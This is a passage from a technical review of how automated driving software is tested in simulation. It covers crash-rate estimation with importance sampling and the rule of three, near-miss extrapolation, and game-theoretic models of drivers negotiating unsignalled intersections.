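The check clearly removes many unsolvable scenarios. But when the planner fails a scenario, the scenario may be unsolvable or the planner may be at fault, and these figures don't distinguish between the two. The same planner also drove in part of the check's training data, which may have made the check look more effective than it is.

Keeping only the ten most likely movements cut collisions to 20%. Keeping 50 instead of 20 raised them only slightly, to 79%, while the other car's speeds became much less like those in real traffic. A limit of 20 is therefore a reasonable compromise for finding plausible dangers. However, it selects movements by how common they are, not by whether they are possible, so it can exclude the rare driver who speeds through a crossing without looking.

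A tester can apply traffic rules to the other road users, for example by penalising the search whenever one of them breaks the law, so that the remaining collisions involve lawful behaviour. Corso and colleagues (2019) instead apply rules to the ego vehicle, counting only collisions in which it violated the RSS rules for more than a set share of the run. In one failure found this way, sensor noise misled the car and it did not stop for a pedestrian walking out in front of it. In a separate experiment, the search found 25 failures caused by pedestrians. When it was rewarded for finding dissimilar failures, it found 15 caused by pedestrians, four caused by the car and six between the two cars.

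An RSS filter can also discard useful failures, because a vehicle may comply with RSS and still hit someone whom an attentive driver would have avoided. All these checks depend on thresholds that somebody chose, so it seems wiser to use them to rank failures for engineers to review than to discard every failure that does not pass.

### What a found failure shows

A reproducible failure in simulation shows that the tested software violates a requirement in that simulated scenario. It shows a defect in the real vehicle only if the scenario could occur on a road and the simulator accurately models whatever caused the failure.

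Failures found in one simulator often do not occur in another. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems leave their lane. Only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. The share rose to 70% when the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads on which both gave similar results. Similar results are useful evidence that a failure is real, but both simulators can contain the same error, and a failure that appears in only one may still be real.

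A simulator can miss real failures as well as produce false ones. Object-level simulation, for example, misses perception errors. The program in *SimFusion* uses paired runs to learn where a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one are likely to agree, and uses the detailed one for everything else. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator as a search using only that simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The detailed simulator is still a model, so *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) ran simulated scenarios on a test track.

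### What an unsuccessful search shows

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes falsification methods as "best-effort", meaning that if the search ends without finding a failure, they cannot guarantee that none exists. Guidance makes these methods fast by concentrating runs on some scenarios, but this leaves the others less tested. Suppose a guided search uses 990,000 of its million runs on hard braking by the other driver and finds no failures. If the remaining 10,000 runs are random, they show with 95% confidence only that no more than about three in 10,000 of the other scenarios fail. With a million random runs and no failures, the limit would be about three in a million. Viswanadha and colleagues accordingly calculated confidence intervals only for Halton sampling, which approximates random sampling.

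When a search finds no failures, a developer can learn a little more by running the same search on a version of the ADS with a known fault. If the search misses that fault, the developer can conclude very little from its finding no failures in the current version. If it finds the fault, there is some evidence that it can find similar ones.

Part-X adds a probabilistic guarantee to the search. It divides the parameter space into boxes, fits a separate Gaussian process in each and classifies a box as safe or failing once the model's uncertainty is low enough. It splits the undecided boxes and samples them again. It then estimates the probability that failures exist, where they lie and how much of the space they occupy. Separate models help where behaviour changes suddenly across the parameter space, such as where an ADS switches from giving way to going first.

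The guarantee assumes that the same inputs always produce the same run and that the robustness value varies continuously within small regions. The researchers demonstrated the method on mathematical test functions and a model of an F-16 fighter, not on traffic with many road users. If an ADS fails only in a very narrow range of starting distances, a smooth model fitted to runs on either side of that range could classify the whole region as safe. Even an accurate estimate measures a share of the parameter space rather than a crash rate.

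## Estimating how often failures would occur

A search can show that the ego vehicle crashes in some encounters where the other driver fails to yield, but not how often such crashes would happen on the road. Developers therefore also estimate a crash rate, per mile or per encounter.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) was an early attempt to estimate how often a complete driving system would fail. It estimates the probability that time to collision (TTC) falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic. It does not try to define "correct" driving, because a vehicle may have to break a traffic rule to avoid a crash.

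### Driving without a death

In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

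The formula follows from the chance of a lucky clean record. If the probability of a death in any one mile is p, a fleet gets through n miles without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million. The same formula shows that if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). So after a million random runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million.

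The vehicle fails the test if a death occurs before the end. A tester who wants to allow for one death has to plan for about 435 million miles from the start. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that extending a test after a failure would give an unsafe vehicle a second chance to pass by luck. It also shows that the safety standard ISO 21448 uses the same formula without prescribing a confidence level. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

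Measuring the rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, testers need about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. Kalra and Paddock's formulas give these distances:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to match it | Miles to measure it within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
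| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Road driving can therefore provide enough evidence about crashes and injuries, but hardly about deaths. Even the nearly 200 million driverless miles Waymo reports would be too few. Betschinske and colleagues add that a small change to a system can alter its behaviour considerably, so miles driven with older software may no longer be evidence about the current version.

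### Simulating the rare event more often

Plain simulation has the same difficulty. Suppose that the ego vehicle has priority at the crossing and that the other driver fails to yield in one of 10,000 encounters. If one in 100 of those failures ends in a crash, and there are no crashes when the other driver yields, the crash rate is one in a million encounters.

With n runs and a crash probability of p, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million runs if p is one in a million. In almost all of those runs, the other driver yields and there is no crash.

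Importance sampling makes the rare behaviour common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. The tester has the other driver fail to yield in half the runs, and gives each run a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic ÷ probability in the simulation

A run in which the driver fails to yield has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and a run in which the driver yields has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that crashed, divided by the number of runs. In 20,000 runs, the driver fails to yield about 10,000 times and about 100 of those runs crash:

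100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 0.000001

This estimate is correct and again has a relative standard error of about 10%, because it is based on 100 crashes, but it took one five-thousandth of the runs.

If the other driver failed to yield in every run, 10,000 runs would be enough, but the tester would never see how the ADS behaves when that driver yields. The method gives the right answer on average only if the simulation can produce every kind of encounter that might end in a crash.

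Even when testers simulate both kinds of encounter, almost every test can give a wrong estimate, although the average over many tests is correct. Suppose the ADS has a second fault, which causes a crash in one in a million encounters where the other driver yields. The true crash rate is now two in a million. The 10,000 runs with a yielding driver have only a 1% chance of exposing the fault, so the tester will almost certainly report one in a million, with a misleadingly small standard error. If the fault does appear once, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million.

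### An error that more runs do not remove

The figure of one failure to yield in 10,000 encounters is an assumption about how people drive. If drivers fail to yield three times as often, the true crash rate is three per million encounters, but the calculation still gives one per million. More runs would reduce the sampling error but would not correct the assumption, so the tester would report 1.0 ± 0.1 crashes per million encounters after 20,000 runs and 1.00 ± 0.01 after two million.

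Once someone discovers the error, the tester can triple the weights of the existing runs and get three in a million without new simulations. A careful tester would also reweight the runs to report the crash rate for a range of assumptions. It is harder to correct the estimate if drivers fail to yield in a different way than the model assumes, for example by accelerating into the crossing instead of rolling in slowly. The share of these encounters that end in a crash would then also change, and the tester would need new runs to find it. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in the behaviour, movement and frequency of dangerous events in existing simulations, and uses real crash data to guide its simulated road users.

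### Choosing when to interfere

A driver in a traffic simulation makes many choices during a run, and the weight of the run is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose a driver brakes in a quarter of all steps and the tester raises this to half. A step with braking then has a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and a step without it has a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight, which determines how much the estimate varies, is 1.25 after one step and 87 after 20. After 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving by one car at ten steps per second, it is about five billion.

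The remedy is to let simulated road users behave normally nearly all the time and to interfere only at a few dangerous moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose how strongly to interfere. At each step, a "criticality" measure estimates whether a crash could happen within the next second or so. If it could, the network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre. If not, all road users behave as usual.

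Training such a network is difficult because almost every step of ordinary traffic is uncritical and adds only noise. "Dense" training removes these steps from the data and joins the critical ones together, so that the reward at the end of a run passes directly from each critical step to the one before. In a demonstration that rewarded the network only for causing crashes, this removed 80.5% of the runs and 99.3% of all steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

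To estimate a crash rate, the researchers changed the reward. A run without a crash received zero, and a run with a crash received a penalty that grew with the run's weight. This trains the network not to produce the occasional crash with a very large weight, which would make the estimate unstable.

The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

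| Test | Plain runs | Runs with the trained network | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

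The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source ADS. It drove on otherwise empty tracks at the American Center for Mobility and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. An augmented-reality system placed virtual cars around it and sent the real car's movements back to the simulator, so the virtual drivers could respond.

Feng and colleagues checked the method on the short highway by making about 234 million plain runs. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but after weighting, the estimate, the mix of crash types and the impact speeds all agreed with those from the plain runs. This is strong evidence that the reweighting works. Nobody could make the same check on the tracks, where the figure of 25 million plain runs was calculated.

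The check matters because one version of the training seemed to be succeeding, as it caused more and more crashes, but its estimate was too low. Feng and colleagues also define "unbiased" as agreeing on average with their simulated normal traffic, so the crash rate will be wrong if that traffic is wrong.

Liu and Feng (2024) named the underlying problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Dangerous events are so rare, among so many variables, that most data contain almost no information about them. They prove that if one in 10ʳ examples is critical, training on all the data makes the estimated direction of improvement at least 10ʳ times as variable as training on the critical examples alone. If 0.7% of steps are critical, as in the demonstration above, this minimum factor is about 140. The proof assumes that uncritical examples contribute nothing on average and that the size of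 an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is critical.

The problem gets worse as vehicles improve, since a safer ADS produces fewer failures to learn from. Liu and Feng suggest using more data from rare events, building models that reason better about unfamiliar situations, and preventing dangerous situations, for example with formal methods or roadside sensors. The last two approaches may make a vehicle safer, but a tester still has to measure how safe it is.

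### Newer estimates

The Michigan researchers have since developed the approach into a test that an outside organisation could run on any ADS. Simulated drivers modelled on ordinary traffic may crash at an unrealistic rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore give each simulated driver a small probability of temporarily overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours. They then adjust the probabilities of different human errors, by at most a factor of two per round, until the simulated crashes match crash statistics.

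Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the test to Autoware Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity. From about 3,500 runs, each at most one lap, they estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The runs also exposed a fault that left the vehicle stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed the fault. The ADS received the true positions of all other road users, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. The high crash rate also makes this an easy case for the method, because plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles.

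The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had tuned the drivers' errors to crash statistics, so this match is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic than it would otherwise be. A simulation can also match the overall crash rate while being wrong about how often drivers make errors and how often those errors cause crashes. At the crossing, one crash per million encounters between human drivers could mean that drivers fail to yield once in 10,000 encounters and 1 in 100 of those failures causes a crash, or that they fail to yield three times as often and 1 in 300 causes a crash. If an ADS crashed in 1 in 100 of the encounters where a human driver failed to yield to it, it would crash once per million encounters in the first case and three times per million in the second.

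Liu and colleagues' method also uses a model of human driving, in place of the ADS, to decide which moments are dangerous. An ADS may fail where a person would not, and they cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Subset simulation does not require the tester to know in advance which behaviour is dangerous. It breaks a rare crash into a series of less rare steps. At the crossing, one run in ten might have a post-encroachment time (PET) below 2 seconds. The program makes small changes to those runs, and one in ten of the new runs might fall below a stricter limit. If six such steps lead to a collision, the crash probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. If the runs within each step were independent, about 32,000 in total would give a relative standard error of 10%. In practice the runs resemble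 the ones they came from, so the program needs more. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of ADS testing in industry, reports that practitioners say they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many parameters remain a key limitation.

Results on commercial software are still scarce. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied two methods for finding rare failures to a commercial trucking system and found collisions during merges and cut-ins where plain simulation found none. A developer would still have to estimate how often the conditions behind those collisions occur.

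*Sim2Val* (2025) uses real driving to correct the simulation. Its estimate combines three averages:

real runs + b × (many simulated runs − simulated copies of the real runs)

Suppose a car deviates from the centre of its lane by an average of 0.30 m in the real runs, 0.34 m in simulated copies of those runs and 0.38 m in a much larger simulated set. With b = 1, the estimate is 0.30 + (0.38 − 0.34) = 0.34 m. If the simulator always adds 0.04 m, that error cancels in the subtraction. In tests with real driving logs, the method cut the variance by up to 82.9%, as much as driving nearly six times as many real runs would. This method addresses the problem of a wrong traffic model most directly, but it works for things that happen on every drive. Real runs contain too few crashes to correct a simulated crash rate.

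### Combining frequency and severity

A crash rate of one in a million encounters could mean scraped bumpers or deaths. Liu and colleagues therefore sort crashes by the difference in speed at impact, in four bands from below 5 mph to above 15 mph. Multiplying the crash rate in each band by the average harm in that band and adding the results gives the expected harm. The estimated rate is usually least certain for the most serious band. If only five of 100 simulated crashes fall in that band, and all crashes have the same weight, the relative standard error of its rate is about 45%, compared with 10% for the overall crash rate.

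ISO 21448 also describes a calculation in the other direction, from an accepted rate of harm to an accepted rate of driving errors. Suppose an ADS sometimes pulls out when it should wait, and a regulator accepts one injury from this error per 100 million crossings. Another car is close enough to be in danger in one of 50 such errors, nobody prevents the crash in one of 20 of those cases, and one crash in ten injures someone. One error in 10,000 then causes an injury, so the ADS may make the error once in 10,000 crossings. By the rule of three, a tester would need 30,000 crossings without the error to support that rate, compared with 300 million without an injury.

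The saving depends on the three fractions being right for this ADS. If the ADS pulls out mainly because it has failed to detect an approaching car, another car is nearby almost every time, and the accepted error rate has to be about 50 times lower. Betschinske and colleagues warn that such probabilities can depend on the system under test, so it is risky to take them from an earlier vehicle or from human drivers.

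### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, but counting them does not give a crash rate. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of near-miss measures, describes how researchers use extreme value theory to bridge the gap. They fit a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extend it to the point of collision, where TTC reaches zero. If u is the TTC below which an encounter counts as a near miss, the probability that a near miss becomes a crash is:

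R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ describe how quickly near misses become rarer as TTC falls. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). Suppose a crossing has 200 near misses a year, with u = 1.5 s and σ = 0.3 s.

| Shape ξ | Near misses that become crashes | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 150 | 1.3 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | None | 0 |

With 100 near misses to fit, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data could hardly distinguish between these three answers.

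*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, University of Leeds, 2026) compared crash predictions from simulation with police records from five signalised intersections. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic at each intersection five times with a rule-based driver model, and again with one trained on over 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. Near misses simulated with the trained model gave crash predictions in line with the records. Those simulated with the rule-based model gave no meaningful prediction, though the researchers used its default settings and suspect that calibrating it to each site would have helped. Counting the crashes simulated with the trained model also gave poor predictions, probably because its training data contained few real crashes.

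This is encouraging, but the records are a weak test, because three crashes at an intersection in three years give a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.9 crashes a year. In addition, the study was of human drivers, whose crashes may often be near misses that went slightly worse.

The connection between near misses and crashes is less certain for an ADS. Betschinske and colleagues rate the validity of extreme value methods anywhere from negative to positive on a three-level scale that they describe as subjective. These methods assume that crashes are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. An ADS that fails to detect one car in a million may brake early and smoothly for all the others, so its near misses would not help predict a crash with the undetected car.

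## Negotiation at intersections and models of strategic drivers

A simulated crash rate depends on how often the other driver fails to give way, and at an unsignalled crossing the ego vehicle's behaviour partly determines how often that happens. The other driver will probably go first if the ego vehicle slows early, but may brake if the ego vehicle holds its speed. Testers therefore need simulated drivers that respond to what the ego vehicle seems about to do.

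### What makes an encounter an interaction

In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) define a space-sharing conflict as a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. An interaction occurs when such a conflict influences the behaviour of at least two of the road users. They need not be on a collision course. For example, two drivers who both ease off the accelerator because they might meet at the crossing are interacting, even if their cars would have missed each other by a second.

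Road users interact only when they adapt to each other. A pedestrian who waits for a car to pass, while its driver neither slows nor looks, is avoiding a moving obstacle. The same is true of an ADS in log replay, because the recorded driver cannot adapt to it. Log replay therefore cannot test how an ADS interacts with other drivers.

Whether an encounter counts as an interaction depends on what the observer knows. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road while looking at a phone. The driver of an approaching car may see an obvious conflict, the pedestrian is unaware of it, and a bystander who thinks the pedestrian has noticed the car may be unsure. This makes interactions hard to count in recordings, because positions and speeds do not show whether a driver kept a steady speed out of inattention or to signal that the other person should wait.

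Road users also communicate through their movements. Braking early slows the car and also shows the other driver that it will probably give way. Explicit signals can be more ambiguous than movement. In the earlier studies that Markkula and colleagues drew on, drivers sometimes flashed their headlights to insist on going first and sometimes to let someone else go. They also cite research that identified a key factor in fatal intersection crashes as one driver's mistaken belief that another would yield.

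### Why each driver's expectation matters

Suppose each driver at the crossing must either go or give way. A driver who gives way while the other goes loses two seconds. If both give way, each loses six seconds before one of them moves. If both go, they crash, which counts as a loss of 100 seconds. The first number in each cell is the ego vehicle's payoff and the second is the other driver's.

| | Other driver gives way | Other driver goes |
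|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle gives way | −6, −6 | −2, 0 |
| Ego vehicle goes | 0, −2 | −100, −100 |

If the other driver goes, the ego vehicle does better to give way (−2 rather than −100). If the other driver gives way, it does better to go (0 rather than −6). Let p be the probability that the other driver gives way. Going is better when

−100(1 − p) > −6p − 2(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 98/104, or about 94%. With a crash penalty of 1,000 seconds, the threshold rises to 99.4%. An ADS that meets a moving obstacle only has to estimate where it will go. When it meets another driver, its own behaviour also changes p, since slowing down makes the other driver more likely to go.

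The table has two stable outcomes, each with a different car going first, and the payoffs do not determine which will occur. The game also has a symmetric solution, in which each driver goes with a probability of 5.8%. Neither driver could do better by changing strategy alone, but one encounter in 300 would end in a crash, and in 89% both cars would wait. Real drivers do far better, so a useful model needs some way for them to settle who goes first.

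### Leaders, followers and levels of reasoning

A leader-follower game settles the order by giving the drivers different roles. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the car nearer to the intersection leads. If the drivers cannot tell which is nearer, the car on the right leads, and if neither is on the other's right, a car going straight leads one that is turning. Once both cars are inside, the one nearer to its exit leads.

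The follower chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst result of going is −100 and the worst result of giving way is −6, so the follower gives way. The leader predicts this and goes. In the original encounter, the ego vehicle is 30 m from the conflict zone and the other car is 32 m away, so the ego vehicle leads if drivers can judge a difference of 2 m. If they cannot, the car coming from the right leads. The follower may enter the intersection before the leader has left if their movements do not conflict.

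When four cars reach an intersection together from four directions, each has another car on its right, so none has priority over all the others and they all stop. Li and colleagues resolve this deadlock by letting each stopped driver edge forward with a set probability at each time step. In a simulation with eight cars arriving at once, one edged forward and crossed, and the others followed in clockwise order. They report that with an earlier model, whose drivers could only stop or go, almost half the runs with six cars ended in deadlock.

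Edging forward is realistic behaviour for simulated drivers, but it can hide a fault in the ADS under test. If the simulated drivers always end the stand-off, an ADS that never moves first will still get across. To expose the fault, a tester needs some simulated drivers that keep waiting.

Level-k reasoning distinguishes drivers by what they expect of others rather than by their roles. A level-0 driver takes no account of what others will decide. A level-1 driver chooses the best response to level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver the best response to level-1 drivers. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines a level-0 driver as one who treats every other car as stationary. At the crossing, this driver sees an empty conflict zone and goes. A level-1 driver expects that and gives way. A level-2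 driver expects the other car to give way, and goes.

Two level-1 drivers may therefore wait for each other, and two level-2 drivers may crash, while a level-1 driver and a level-2 driver can usually cross without trouble. Tian and colleagues simulate traffic with only these two levels, citing experiments which suggest that most people reason at level 1 or 2. In this model, level-1 drivers are cautious and level-2 drivers are aggressive because of the choice of level-0 driver, not because the experiments showed it. If the level-0 driver always stopped, level-1 drivers would go and level-2 drivers would give way.

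### Testing an ADS among level-1 and level-2 drivers

Tian and colleagues built an early test environment from such drivers. Every 0.25 seconds, each simulated driver holds speed, accelerates or brakes at 2.5 m/s², brakes hard at 5 m/s², or turns left or right at 45 degrees per second. The model searches 1,296 possible sequences of four actions for the best one, carries out its first action and then plans again. It scores each sequence by adding up the following rewards over the four steps, with each step counting 20% less than the one before.

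| What the model predicts at a step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car's 5 m by 2 m rectangle overlaps another car's | −1,000 |
| The car crosses the edge of the road | −500 |
| A larger rectangle around the car, 8 m by 2.4 m, overlaps another car's | −100 |
| The car crosses into oncoming traffic or leaves by the wrong lane | −50 |
| Distance to a point in the target lane | −5 per metre |
| Speed | +1 per m/s |

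Finding a level-2 driver's best action requires first computing the level-1 actions of everyone nearby, which in turn requires the level-0 actions. To speed this up, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the results of this computation, and it chose the same action in 97.8% of test cases. Its training data included situations that the network's own mistakes had led to. A network trained without them failed to steer round the central island of a roundabout in one run, because a small error had put the car in a position unlike those in its training data.

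They tested two controllers for the ego vehicle. The adaptive controller uses each driver's recent actions to estimate whether that driver is at level 1 or level 2, and plans its response accordingly. The rule-based controller accelerates unless a car on a crossing path is within a set yielding distance. When a car is that close, the controller picks the acceleration that will keep it furthest from the nearest such car.

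The test area, modelled on part of Los Angeles, contained a four-way intersection, two T-junctions and a roundabout, all without signals. The other cars were all level-1, all level-2, or a random mix in equal proportions. Each setting had 2,000 simulated episodes. The collision rate was the share of episodes in which the ego vehicle hit another car or the edge of the road. The deadlock rate was the share in which it avoided a collision but did not get through the area within 300 seconds.

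The adaptive controller did better overall than the rule-based one. Its collision and deadlock rates both rose as traffic became denser, and both were lowest among level-1 drivers and highest among level-2 drivers. With a yielding distance of 14 m, the rule-based controller's deadlock rate kept rising with traffic density, but its collision rate rose and then fell, because in very dense traffic it yielded so often that it had fewer chances to crash. A tester who measured only collisions could have concluded that it copes well with heavy traffic.

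The researchers then varied the yielding distance with 15 other cars in the area. The penalty was 10 points for each collision and 5 for each deadlock. Successful episodes also received a penalty, which was smaller the faster the ego vehicle had driven.

| Yielding distance | Among level-1 drivers | Among level-2 or mixed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 m | Good | Poor, with many collisions |
| 7.5 to 11 m | Worst | Worst |
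| 11.5 to 13 m | Good | Good |
| Longer | Many deadlocks | Many deadlocks |

A short distance makes the ego vehicle aggressive, which works as long as other drivers give way. Between 7.5 and 11 m, its behaviour falls between the two styles and can cause collisions with both kinds of driver. A developer who tested only among level-1 drivers might choose 7 m, and the vehicle would then crash often among aggressive drivers.

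The recommended range of 11.5 to 13 m also depends on the scoring, which treats two deadlocks as equal to one collision, a weighting few regulators would accept. But a heavier penalty for collisions would not necessarily favour a longer distance. In one run, the rule-based controller stopped inside the roundabout for a car that was still some way off, and a level-2 driver who expected it to keep moving ran into it.

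No car in these simulations exceeds 5 m/s (18 km/h), half the speed of the two cars at the crossing. The drivers plan only one second ahead, which is just long enough to stop from 5 m/s by braking hard. Stopping from 10 m/s takes two seconds, so a driver with the same planning method could notice a conflict too late to avoid it. Planning two seconds ahead would require choosing among about 1.7 million sequences instead of 1,296.

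The comparison with real traffic was also limited. Tian and colleagues compared average simulated speeds at a T-junction with those in 56 recorded scenarios. The simulated cars were slower, partly because of the speed cap, but the difference was within the recordings' wide margins of error. The model also closely reproduced two recorded encounters, with one car at level 2 and the rest at level 1. Neither result shows that the model can predict who will go first in a new encounter, or that its drivers crash and deadlock as often as people do.

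### Estimating drivers' preferences at a real junction

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Scenarios Strategy Modeling and Simulation for Automated Driving Testing*, estimate each driver's preferences from recordings instead of assigning a level. They were concerned about overcautious vehicles. They cite an analysis of California test reports from 2015 to 2020 in which automated cars had more than four times the crash rate of human drivers. People were always at fault, but often because the automated car had been too hesitant for them to predict. (The comparison is rough, since people leave many minor crashes unreported.)

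Their model covers left turns across oncoming traffic. Each driver chooses the path that maximises

U = cos θ × own benefit + sin θ × shared benefit

A driver's own benefit is progress along the route, minus a penalty for straying from the middle of the lane. The shared benefit is the distance between the cars at their closest approach, which counts for more when that moment is near. A driver with θ = 0 considers only their own benefit, and one with θ = 45° gives both equal weight. Each driver also expects the other to choose the best path by the same formula. The program calculates one driver's best path, then the other's best response, and repeats this until neither path changes.

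The researchers extracted 130 encounters from recordings of one Shanghai junction during the evening peak. To estimate a driver's θ, they simulated the encounter with many possible values and gave the most weight to those that produced paths closest to the recorded one. When the left-turning driver gave way, the driver going straight usually had a θ near zero. Left-turning drivers who went first fell into two groups, one cooperative and one competitive.

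Sun and colleagues compared their model with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following model. They applied that model to a crossing by treating one car as if it were following the other along a single line.

| | Car-following model | Game-theoretic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average position error, car turning left | 2.60 m | 1.82 m |
| Average position error, car going straight | 3.89 m | 1.73 m |
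| Same car goes first as in the recording | 78.0% | 82.8% |

The position errors fell by 30% and 56%, which gives the reported average improvement of 42.8%. Predicting who goes first matters most in a negotiation, and there the game-theoretic model was right in only about six more encounters in 130 than the car-following model. Its values of θ were also estimated from the same recordings it had to reproduce, so it would probably do less well with drivers outside those recordings. The car-following model was also given information from the recordings, in the form of the shape of each path.

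They then used both models to test a planner from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in encounters where the left-turning driver had originally gone first. The game-theoretic model produced 39 serious conflicts, with a post-encroachment time (PET) below 0.7 seconds, compared with 31 for the car-following model and 20 in log replay. When the planner was making the left turn, it failed to find a workable path in 37.2% of encounters with the game-theoretic model, 9.6% with the car-following model and 7.4% in log replay.

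The paper describes the 25.8% rise in serious conflicts, from 31 to 39, as an improvement in reproducing them. This increase shows that the game-theoretic model makes the test harder, but not that the model is more realistic, because nobody knows how many serious conflicts real drivers would have had with this planner.

### When automated vehicles meet each other

As fleets grow, the other car at an intersection may run the same ADS as the ego vehicle. In an example from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, an automated vehicle avoids a preprogrammed car, but two automated vehicles with the same starting points and destinations collide because each keeps changing its plan in response to the other.

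Vehicles may also wait for each other. In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) count an encounter as a deadlock only if the waiting forms a closed loop, as when car A waits for car B and car B for car A. A time limit would also catch vehicles that are stuck for other reasons. Their program treats A as waiting for B if A has been practically still for five seconds and the path predicted from its motion before it stopped conflicted with B's.

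To find deadlocks, the program adds vehicles whose routes cross and adjusts their starting times so that they arrive together. For example, if the ego vehicle would reach the crossing after 3.0 seconds and the other car after 3.2, the program would start the ego vehicle 0.1 seconds later and the other car 0.1 seconds earlier. In simulation, Cheng and colleagues tested Roach, a neural network trained by trial and error, and OpenCDA, whose vehicles exchange messages to cooperate. They compared their search with random scenarios and with DoppelTest, an earlier program that also puts several automated vehicles in the same traffic. The table gives the average number of deadlocks found on four road layouts and, in brackets, the number that people confirmed from the recordings.

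| System | Random scenarios | DoppelTest | STCLocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 7.6 (5.4) | 6.2 (5.0) | 65.4 (46.4) |
| OpenCDA | 38.0 (21.8) | 52.6 (29.2) | 122.8 (48.2) |

The search clearly finds more deadlocks than the other methods, although its lead on OpenCDA shrinks when unconfirmed cases are excluded. The researchers were surprised that OpenCDA deadlocked more often than Roach even though its vehicles exchange messages, and they suggest that its fixed rules for cooperating do not suit unfamiliar situations. But the two systems had almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks, so false alarms may account for most of the difference.

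Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* considered such deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority. They thought the method could become more relevant where many automated vehicles operate together. Ranking deadlocks below collisions makes sense when only one car is stuck, but a deadlock can also block the road for all the traffic behind.

DoppelTest searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules. In July 2026, *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* introduced EVITA, a program that searches for interactions instead, on the theory that varied interactions will expose varied failures. It records an interaction when a vehicle changes its plan and something nearby probably caused the change.

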